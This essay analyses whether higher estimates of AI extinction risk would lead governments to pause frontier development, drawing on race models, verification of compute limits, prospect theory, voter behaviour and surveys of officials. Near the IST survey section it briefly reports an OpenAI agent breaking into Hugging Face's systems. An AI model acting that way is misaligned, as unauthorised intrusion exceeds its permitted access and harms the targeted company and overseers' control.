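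The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, this contribution falls to zero as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, so the leader can pause alone for no longer than that without losing its lead.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe from either country's AI. The second column shows results from the same simulation with slower progress, where the leader would need 36 months at full speed.

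| Policy | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In the faster case, a mutual pause of 12 months leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. Most of the benefit of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, since neither country has to resume to avoid being overtaken.

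These figures are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the follower's position are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table's low figures also depend as much on what happens after the pause as on the pause itself. The table assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, a mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 79% risk in the faster case, compared with 94% for the leader's pause and 99% for a race.

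The risk simulations also assume that both countries comply, and the rest of the paper is about whether they would. Growing computing power makes cheating more dangerous. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

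Gan then assumes that both countries must pay for monitoring. In the main example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because a cheat who is caught ends up in a damaging race. Achieving that chance becomes more expensive as the follower's catch-up time shrinks. After 18.9 months of a 36-month pause, the cost exceeds what the countries would gain from cooperating. They could sustain the whole pause if monitoring cost half as much, but would never agree to one if it cost twice as much. A 24-month pause may be easier to sustain than the first 24 months of a longer one, because by about month 17 a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the leader resumed on schedule.

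Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

This agreement can fail if governments fear a race too little or too much. The main example assumes that they see a 40% risk in a mutual race and a 10% risk in a mutual pause. If they saw only a 28% risk in a race, cooperation would be worth so little that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If they saw the simulation's own 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so the follower would not believe its threat to resume. Six months of safety research would reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable again, but by month 10.4 monitoring would have become too expensive.

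This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that extreme danger makes restraint easier. But at that level of danger, the companies in their model would no longer want to race ahead of safety research, whereas Gan's follower still wants to cheat. If both governments are terrified, neither may need a threat to stop it from cheating, but if only one is, the other could infer from its fear that cheating will go unpunished.

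### Assurance that the rival has stopped

Greater fear of extinction can make a government willing to hold back with less proof that its rivals are doing the same, but it does not supply that proof. A president who puts the chance of extinction at 50% knows no more about what is happening in Chinese data centres than one who puts it at 1%.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments might prove to each other that they are keeping to a pause. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices attached to the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Governments would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, such as work on spreading one training run across many sites. Each state would enforce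 these rules at home and let the others check that it was doing so.

Such a system depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that inspectors can find a large data centre but may not be able to find a facility the size of a single rack. It predicts that, as better methods reduce the hardware needed for a violation, the search for hidden computing power will become unworkable before any other part of enforcement. If so, governments that wait until they are frightened enough to pause may no longer be able to check whether others have paused.

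Researchers in both countries are working on the problem. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate. The governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel could help them talk after an accident, but neither could use it to check that the other had stopped training.

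## How national leaders depart from expected-utility reasoning

The governments in the last few sections compare expected payoffs and choose the best option. The reader who commented objected that real decision-makers don't use "utilitarian math". Political scientists have argued about this objection for decades, mostly in connection with war.

### The case for the rational model

In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that leaders start wars only when they expect to gain from them. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) Lindley and Schildkraut quote his description of planning a war as "a rational process consisting of careful and deliberate calculations". He couldn't observe leaders' private estimates, so he used public data. He estimated a state's chance of winning from its strength, discounted for distance,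 and estimated how much two states had to gain or lose by fighting from the similarity of their alliances. By this measure, most states that started wars after 1816 had reason to expect a gain.

Entropic Thoughts' *War*, a blog review of the book, calls the theory "parsimonious, wrong, and useful". Almost every assumption looks false as a description of how people decide, yet the results closely match what happened. Defenders of such models say this match is enough. A skilled billiards player shoots as if solving equations, and a president might likewise respond to the size and likelihood of losses without multiplying the two. Mann's *Explaining the Irrationality of War* describes a related argument by Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations. Waltz accepted that states often act recklessly but thought the international system punishes those that do and rewards rational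 ones.

The theory's predictions may be less impressive than they first appear. Harrison Wagner's 1984 critique, *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't follow from its assumptions, and that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested fits a rival theory better. Bueno de Mesquita later helped develop a game-theoretic successor. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Bennett and Stam tested that model against the other main explanations of war and found that other variables did better.

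Even if expected-utility theory predicted every war correctly, that would be little evidence of how leaders would respond to p(doom). The tests used public data on strength and alliances and never measured what leaders believed. They might be evidence that leaders respond to power, but not that a president would respond if scientists raised their estimate of extinction from 5% to 15%. Waltz's argument that careful states replace reckless ones also fails for extinction, because the first failure would destroy the careful states too. Until then, the states that ignored the danger would look successful. Mann adds that leaders usually decide on war amid rising tension, when anger and panic are more likely than calm calculation.

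### How people weigh losses and probabilities

*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) introduced the best-known alternative to expected utility as a description of how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, an effect called loss aversion. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

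Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these effects in 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. Before accepting an even chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted an even chance of winning about $200. In the formula that best fitted their choices, losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains, and a loss with probability p had the decision weight

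w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The table compares these weights with the students' median answers about a chance of losing $200:

| Chance of losing $200 | Decision weight | Average loss | Sure loss that seemed equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | $2 | $3 |
| 10% | 0.17 | $20 | $23 |
| 50% | 0.45 | $100 | $89 |
| 90% | 0.77 | $180 | $155 |

The sure loss is like what a country would give up for a pause that removed the danger completely. Leaders who thought like these students would give up more than the expected loss to remove a small danger, but less than the expected loss to remove a large one.

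Probability weighting therefore makes people more cautious about small risks but less responsive when those risks grow. If the estimated probability of extinction rises from 1% to 10%, the expected loss grows tenfold, but the decision weight grows only about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17. An increase from 0% to 1% adds about as much weight as an increase from 10% to 14%. The warning that first convinces a leader that extinction is possible could therefore matter more than several later warnings that raise the leader's estimate of the risk.

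It is unclear whether any of this holds for extinction. The students were choosing between modest sums of money, and the formula fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. If a leader treated a 1% risk as zero, they would respond more sharply than an expected-utility maximiser when the estimate reached 10%, because the weight they gave the risk would rise from 0 to 0.17 rather than from 0.01 to 0.10.

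### Whether a leader feels ahead or behind

The reference point can matter as much as the probability. Suppose again that a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as safe AI would be good, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 10%. For a lone government maximising expected utility, describing the options differently would not change that threshold.

Under prospect theory, the risk at which a leader refuses to build AI depends heavily on the leader's reference point. A leader who measures outcomes from today's world sees a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 9. With the 1992 parameter estimates for a typical student, this leader refuses to build once the risk exceeds about 1.7%. A leader who already counts on having safe AI sees never building as a certain loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 10, and refuses only above about 6.6%. At a p(doom) of 4%, the first leader would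 stop and the second would go ahead, although they agree about the odds and the stakes.

When the certain loss is larger, people will accept very bad odds to avoid it. On the 1992 figures, a sure loss of $100 feels as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, which is an average loss of $128. A president who believes that pausing means certain defeat, and that defeat is half as bad as extinction, might therefore race at a p(doom) of 60%, even though pausing has the higher expected utility once p(doom) exceeds 50%. The pattern reverses for gains. People value a sure $100 as much as a 71% chance of winning $200, which is worth $142 on average, so a president who sees the country's lead as something already won may prefer to protect it by pausing.

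Prospect theory doesn't predict which of these attitudes a leader will adopt. Tversky and Kahneman say that no formal theory of framing exists. An American president could compare a pause with the country's present lead over China, the victory advisers have promised, or the country's position if China caught up. Someone who chooses the reference point after the event can explain either a pause or a race, so the theory is a poor basis for forecasting unless researchers measure the reference point beforehand.

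Racing from behind is not good evidence for prospect theory either. Players who had fallen behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose unsafe development more often, as the theory would suggest, but a perfectly rational actor who is behind may do the same, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

### Dangers nobody has experienced

Leaders are probably most likely to treat a small risk as zero when nobody has lived through such a disaster. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A president can remember wars, recessions and a pandemic, but not a takeover by machines. This makes leaders less responsive to experts' warnings. A deadly AI accident could suddenly make them more responsive by giving everyone an example to remember.

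Living through a disaster may have no lasting effect on people's support for preventing another, according to research cited in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024).

Fear can also turn people away from a problem. In a model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, frightened people act against a danger only if they believe their action will work. Otherwise they try to control the fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. If leaders behave this way, a report that raised their p(doom) from 10% to 50% without describing an enforceable pause could make them less willing to discuss one.

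### When experts cannot agree on a probability

In practice, one adviser may tell a leader that the probability of extinction is 1% and another that it is 50%, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities, how the system works, or how to value the outcomes.

One alternative is to choose the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the difference between a choice's result and the best result available in hindsight. A lone government facing a gain of 1 or a loss of 9 from building would refuse to build under both rules. Its worst result is −9 if it builds and 0 if it refuses, and its largest possible regret is 9 if it builds and 1 if it refuses.

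Neither rule gives a government much reason to pause if its rival will race anyway. In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the worst case against such a rival is −9 whether the government pauses or races. If the winner's AI is safe, pausing is worth −1 and racing is worth 0 on average, so a government trying to avoid regret would race.

Under these rules, a leader's p(doom) also has no effect on the decision, even when the rules lead to caution. A leader who follows them acts the same way at 1% as at 50%.

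A leader can instead work with the whole range of estimates. If the break-even probability is 10%, a range of 1%–50% doesn't settle the choice, and neither does a new study that shifts it to 2%–60%. But some actions make sense across the whole range. A government could pay for inspectors, locate the large computing clusters, and decide in advance which test results would trigger a pause. These preparations would waste little if the danger turned out to be small, and they would tie later action to evidence that advisers might agree on more easily than a probability.

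Most people dislike bets with unknown odds. Tversky and Kahneman recall an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people preferred to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls rather than one with unknown proportions. This dislike doesn't clearly favour a pause, because a leader may know as little about China's response as about the behaviour of superintelligence. But people often accept vague odds on subjects they feel they understand, so a president who has spent decades dealing with foreign governments might prefer to gamble on a treaty rather than on superintelligence.

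Expert disagreement also lets a leader choose the estimate that fits a decision already made for other reasons. Belief may then appear to have a strong effect on action, even though the decision came first.

### What experiments on politicians show

Prospect theory came from experiments on students, and experienced politicians might be less prone to the biases those experiments found. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving decision problems to serving members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel.

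One problem asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a deadly disease. In the best-known version, the disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first. The study's *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* give results for 154 politicians. 41% chose the gamble when the wording emphasised lives saved, compared with 80% when it emphasised deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%.

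The probabilities and outcomes were identical, so the wording alone shifted the politicians' choices by about 39 percentage points. Wording could also affect leaders considering a pause. They may respond differently if an adviser describes the pause as protecting what the country has than if the adviser describes it as giving up what the country could have had.

Another problem tested the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with a project because of what one has already spent on it. In it, a government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and had recovered less than it expected. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they said would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens.

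This suggests that politicians could find it hard to halt AI projects after spending heavily on them. But it isn't clear evidence of a fallacy, because anyone who believed the officials' forecast had a good reason to continue. Politicians were also no more likely to continue after a larger shortfall, approving the money 86% of the time when the shortfall was $50 million and 81% when it was $200 million.

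The politicians also tended to favour whichever economic plan the researchers described as the current policy. They chose it 67% of the time, against 64% for citizens, a difference that could be due to chance. This preference helps AI development while that is the current policy, but it would help keep a pause in place once one had begun.

In one study, politicians were no more impatient than citizens. The researchers offered both groups a choice between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, politicians agreed to wait for $14.3 million and citizens for $14.6 million. Mentioning an election had no clear effect on the politicians' answers. If leaders are reluctant to make sacrifices now for safety later, the reason may have more to do with their jobs than their characters.

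In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding the politicians that they would have to answer to the public made them more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to run again.

Joshua Kertzer compared political elites with the public in 2022, using 162 experimental effects from 26 studies that included both groups. Their responses differed reliably in only 19 cases. This is weak evidence that findings about ordinary people apply to politicians, because most of the experiments hardly affected anyone, as Guntermann and Lenz (2022) point out in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. After they removed unsuitable cases, only 28 of the remaining 139 effects were statistically significant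 among the public and 30 among elites. The two groups differed in 63% of the effects that were significant among elites.

The 63% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because some of the cases selected for strong elite responses showed them by chance. Still, the similarity is less certain than Kertzer's headline figure suggests. None of these experiments involved asking a head of government about extinction.

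### What voters reward

A leader who pauses AI development suffers politically right away and may get no credit if the pause prevents a disaster. The clearest evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but did not measurably respond to spending on preparation, although the paper estimates that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of damage.

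Presidents spent accordingly, with federal spending averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than preparation, and most of them apply to a pause. Relief is often paid to particular people, whereas preparation protects everyone a little. The benefits of preparation may come after the leader has left office. Voters also can't see what would have happened without it. If a president paused AI development and nothing went wrong, critics could say the pause had been unnecessary.

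Elections can make a leader ignore even a danger that the leader believes in. A president who cares only about re-election might have a 55% chance of winning if AI development continues and a 50% chance after a pause that removes the danger. Pausing is then the better strategy only if the risk of disaster before the election exceeds about 9%, because 91% of 55% is about 50%. A disaster after the election makes no difference to this president. If p(doom) is 10% over the next decade, spread evenly, the risk in the two years before an election is about 2%, so the president would let development continue.

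Real presidents care about more than re-election, and voters may be more farsighted than this evidence suggests. Gilens and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When asked to choose, 69% preferred preventing disasters and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Survey answers have no direct consequences for respondents, but voters also passed local ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as other measures.

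These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. A new flood barrier gets less attention than a rescue. A pause in frontier development would be front-page news, so a president might get more credit for it than for a barrier. But voters would also hear a lot about its drawbacks, and about a danger much less familiar than a flood.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the foreign-policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A leader who makes the same mistake might reject an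 international pause that voters would have supported.

Distrust is harder to overcome than lack of information. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on preventing disasters but cannot observe a politician's motives. Fully rational voters may then punish a leader who spends more. Voters could similarly suspect that a president who halted AI development was protecting favoured companies from competition or seeking more power. The president's sincere fear of catastrophe would then not be enough to make a pause popular.

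### Whose support the leader needs

Bueno de Mesquita himself moved away from treating the state as a single decision-maker, which he describes in *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models* as part of a wider change among rational-choice scholars. He and three colleagues set out their selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. That coalition may include tens of millions of voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, officials and business owners in a dictatorship.

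A leader can reward a small coalition with private benefits such as contracts and jobs. In a large coalition each person's share would be tiny, so the leader does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as safety. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points and each supporter counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, so the pause is worth 2 to each of them. If frontier development provides 1,000 units of private benefits, members of a coalition of 100 get 10 each and oppose the pause, while members of a coalition of 10,000 get 0.1 each and support it.

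The smaller coalition would accept the pause if it lowered the risk by more than ten percentage points. Selectorate theory therefore suggests that an autocrat's supporters need to be much more worried than a democratic leader's before they accept a pause. Their decision depends on how dangerous they think AI is, which may differ from what the leader thinks.

Several things could reverse this prediction. Economic growth and military security also benefit everyone, so a democratic leader has reasons to continue development. AI companies can influence a democratic leader through donations, lobbying and jobs. An autocrat has fewer people to compensate for a pause. The theory also holds that an autocrat's supporters tend to stay loyal when the leader could easily replace them from a large selectorate. That loyalty gives an autocrat who fears extinction more freedom to act on that fear, and ties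 national policy unusually closely to one person's p(doom).

### Who can block a pause, and who reports the odds

Even a leader with enough political support has to work through a government. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which studies Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, sets out two alternatives to viewing the state as a single rational actor. In the first, government action is the output of organisations following their routines. In the second, usually called bureaucratic politics, it results from bargaining between officials with different duties and interests, and may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

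An official's position tends to shape which danger they see as greatest. A defence minister is responsible for what happens if a rival gets ahead, and an economics minister for what happens if investment collapses. The head of an AI safety institute might argue for a pause, but would probably be junior to the ministers. A pause also needs several departments to cooperate, while continuing development needs no new decision. If a pause needed four departments to agree, and each independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 24% of the time.

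Government routines also limit a leader's options. Armies have plans for war and central banks have plans for a financial crisis. But however frightened a leader becomes, a government cannot readily carry out a pause if it has no agency that can locate large computing clusters and order them to stop.

Officials also control much of what the leader hears about the danger. A scientist's estimate of 20% might reach the president as "a serious but unlikely risk", alongside an intelligence report that describes a rival's progress in detail. AI companies know the most about their newest systems and have an interest in how the government interprets the evidence. The bargaining that decides the policy therefore also helps determine the president's p(doom).

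Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that accounts like Allison's make presidents look weaker than they are. A president appoints senior officials, can overrule them and decides whom to consult. A determined leader could put worried scientists in important posts and create an agency to enforce a pause. Bureaucratic politics might then strengthen the link between fear and action, because the new agency would have its own reasons to keep reporting the danger and defending the pause. This seems more likely in a government that has already decided to act than in one that is still deciding.

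### Fear of losing power

Leaders also have selfish reasons to stop frontier development. In a war, leaders are usually protected while other people die, but an AI catastrophe would kill them, their families and their whole winning coalition. Even a leader who cares little about the public therefore has reason to respond to a higher p(doom), if the disaster seems likely within their lifetime.

AI could also threaten a leader's power without killing anyone. A company with superintelligence might become stronger than the government that is supposed to regulate it. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that superintelligence could also make a coup easier. An autocrat who mainly worries about rivals at home may take this danger more seriously than a democratic leader who expects to leave office in a few years. Fear of losing power could justify drastic action at a p(doom) far below the break-even probability,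 since a company could overpower the government without causing a catastrophe.

The form of that action depends on whom or what the leader fears losing power to. A leader who mainly fears AI companies can take over their laboratories and continue the work under government control, but this would leave the risk of losing control of the AI itself. A leader who believes that nobody, including the state, could control the AI has a much stronger reason to pause frontier development.

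## What officials and the public believe, and whether belief raises support for a pause

In 2025, a commenter on an online forum about AI risk guessed that "FBI agents would rain out of the sky" if the US government genuinely believed that AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone. The commenter suspected that policymakers care much less than the forum's readers about the estimated probability of extinction. To check, the commenter proposed a poll asking national security officials which measures they would support at a given probability. Readers offered help with funding but warned that serving officials might not reply and that former officials might think differently from them.

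If the guess is right that governments would act if they believed the risk of extinction was 25%, a government that hasn't acted must believe the risk is lower. The reader who dismissed "utilitarian math" would say that a leader could believe the risk is 25% and still do nothing. To find out who is right, researchers would have to ask officials both what they believe and what they would do.

### What national security officials believe

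The closest thing to that poll is the AI Risk Barometer, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, of whom 87% were serving or former US government employees. Their median length of service was ten years. IST's chief executive said the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

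The respondents are not a representative sample of officials. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. About 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they had probably thought about the danger more than most of their colleagues. The published figures also combine current and former officials. The Future of Life Institute, which proposed the six-month pause in 2023, supported the survey as a partner, although IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

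The answers that bear most directly on p(doom) were:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents chose less than 1% |
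| Highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to choose |

Half of the respondents put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33% or less, although one of the survey's authors told the launch event that they were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", as Mauro records. Most of the sample put the chance of extinction below 1%, even over a much longer period, so they apparently think people could lose control of an AI and survive, or get control back. Few of them can have held the belief described in the forum commenter's prediction, so their answers can't show what officials would do if they put the chance of extinction at 25%.

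IST compared each person's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe before 2050 with the risk that person would accept. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. IST combines the first two groups to report that 61% placed the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, or just under a third of everyone who took part. A heading in the report's appendix says that most experts put the risk above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 did.

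Even so, about 25 people with national security experience think AI is more dangerous than society should tolerate. The highest risk they would accept is roughly a break-even probability, although each was judging for society as a whole. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe but expects a 10% chance should, by their own standard, oppose going ahead.

It is much less clear whether they do oppose it. In the nearest policy question, respondents had to balance the speed of AI development against safety. A balanced approach was the most popular answer, at 38%, while 32% favoured safety, including 12% who favoured it strongly, and 29% favoured speed. About 35 people leaned towards safety, and about 34 put the risk at or above their limit. These two groups could be almost entirely the same people or mostly different people, so the link between belief and policy may be strong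 or almost absent. IST has the answers needed to compare the groups but hasn't published the comparison.

IST did not ask about a pause either. Only 10% of respondents wanted to give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which describes much of what the leading companies are trying to build. But someone can prefer narrower or less autonomous systems without wanting the government to stop work on the others. A majority (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were against. Some of the rest doubted that such agreements could work or be enforced. An agreement on weapons would still leave companies free to train more capable models.

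Other answers suggest why a worried official might still hesitate to support a pause. When respondents rated ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, about three-quarters thought testing models would be effective, while international coordination, which a mutual pause depends on, ranked last. More than half named better health as a benefit of AI, and over a quarter expected material abundance or relief from work. Officials who think these benefits are larger have reason to accept more risk.

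Several respondents also wrote that the government has no threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. Among all respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would appear before AI reached human-level ability in every field, and 39% were sceptical. If such signs do appear, they could raise officials' fears while the government still has no clear way to act on them.

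A better version of the forum commenter's poll would ask each official whether they would support a pause if China paused too, and whether they would support one if China kept going. It would ask both questions at several probabilities of extinction within a stated period. The answers would give the official's cooperation threshold and unilateral threshold, respectively. If the models of the race describe how officials think, the cooperation threshold should be much lower. The answers would still be hypothetical, since imagining a 25% chance of extinction doesn't feel the same as believing in one.

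IST stopped collecting answers just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An official who saw loss of control as theoretical in June might have answered differently in August.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Unlike the IST survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* allows a comparison over time. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials were randomly sampled from those serving counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

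| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Want the government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who want this | 75% | 84% |

Pessimism and support for regulation rose by similar amounts, as one would expect if fear leads to support for action. But each wave surveyed different people, so nobody can tell whether the officials who became more pessimistic also came to support regulation. ChatGPT could have caused both changes separately. An official might have wanted rules simply because constituents were using AI and asking about it.

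The evidence on more specific fears is also mixed. When the researchers counted "don't know" as a neutral answer, they found no statistically significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, democracy, misinformation or anything else on the list between 2025 and 2050. When they estimated what the undecided would have said, they found that officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation. So the claim that support for regulation rose without a matching rise in specific fears depends on how one treats "don't know" answers.

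Party differences in support for regulation are harder to explain by beliefs about AI. Democrats and Republicans had broadly similar expectations of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation in general and of most of the specific policies in the survey. The parties may differ instead in their views of what governments should do about dangers of any kind.

Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction or about halting development. Local officials are unlikely to have to decide on a pause, and 52% of them said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Their answers are better evidence of how politicians react when AI suddenly becomes prominent than of how a president would react to a higher estimate of extinction risk.

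### Do worried members of the public want to stop AI?

Researchers know more about how fear of AI relates to policy views among the public than among officials, because several surveys of the public measured both in the same people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the national population in age, education, income and other respects.

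Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging the ratings of four statements, which said that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They measured support for a slowdown with three statements about campaigns and regulation. They measured support for bans by averaging the ratings of three more, which proposed banning the development of AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI. The first two proposed bans are close to a permanent pause in frontier development.

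People who saw more risk were much more likely to support both a slowdown and bans. The researchers compared people who were alike in age, gender, income, education, race, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. Those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored 0.49 standard deviations (about 0.8 points) higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 (about 1.0 point) higher on support for bans. When it left out perceived risk, the analysis explained between 20% and 28% of the differences between people in their support for these policies, compared with 46% when it was included.

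The link may have little to do with extinction in particular. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.9, where 4 is neutral) but leaned towards supporting all three bans (4.6 to 4.8). Many people therefore seem willing to ban very advanced AI without thinking it will probably kill everyone, perhaps because they expect lesser harms or see little benefit in it.

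The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who already dislikes AI may agree both that it is dangerous and that the government should ban it. The analysis assumes that each extra point of worry adds the same amount of support, so it can't reveal a threshold at which people suddenly favour a ban, or the flattening that probability weighting would produce.

Trust made a smaller difference. People with more trust in the government's ability to regulate AI supported slowdowns and bans more, while people who trusted AI technology supported them less. The finding about trust in government loosely fits Witte's idea that frightened people act when they believe the action will work.

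*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 396 registered American voters with 118 AI researchers in October 2023. Voters rated 18 dangers, from loss of privacy to extinction, as more likely and more harmful than the researchers did. They were also more inclined to slow AI down when offered a choice between accelerating, continuing at the same rate, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. But the two groups differ in many ways besides their fears, including how they earn a living, and the comparison doesn't show whether the most worried voters were the ones who wanted a pause.

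### Attempts to change people's minds

An experiment could test whether a higher p(doom) causes people to support a pause. Researchers would show a random half of the participants something that raises their p(doom), then ask everyone whether they support a pause. Several studies have done parts of this experiment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from Greg Kestin and the audience for most of an hour. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A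 third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it, and the rest kept it the same.

Newcomers changed their p(doom) estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. If leaders respond the same way, a first briefing could shift their estimates more than later briefings would.

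The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This was the study's closest measure of support for action, but it falls short of measuring support for a pause, since a person can call something a priority without accepting any particular sacrifice. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the study's authors. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with him right after listening to him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

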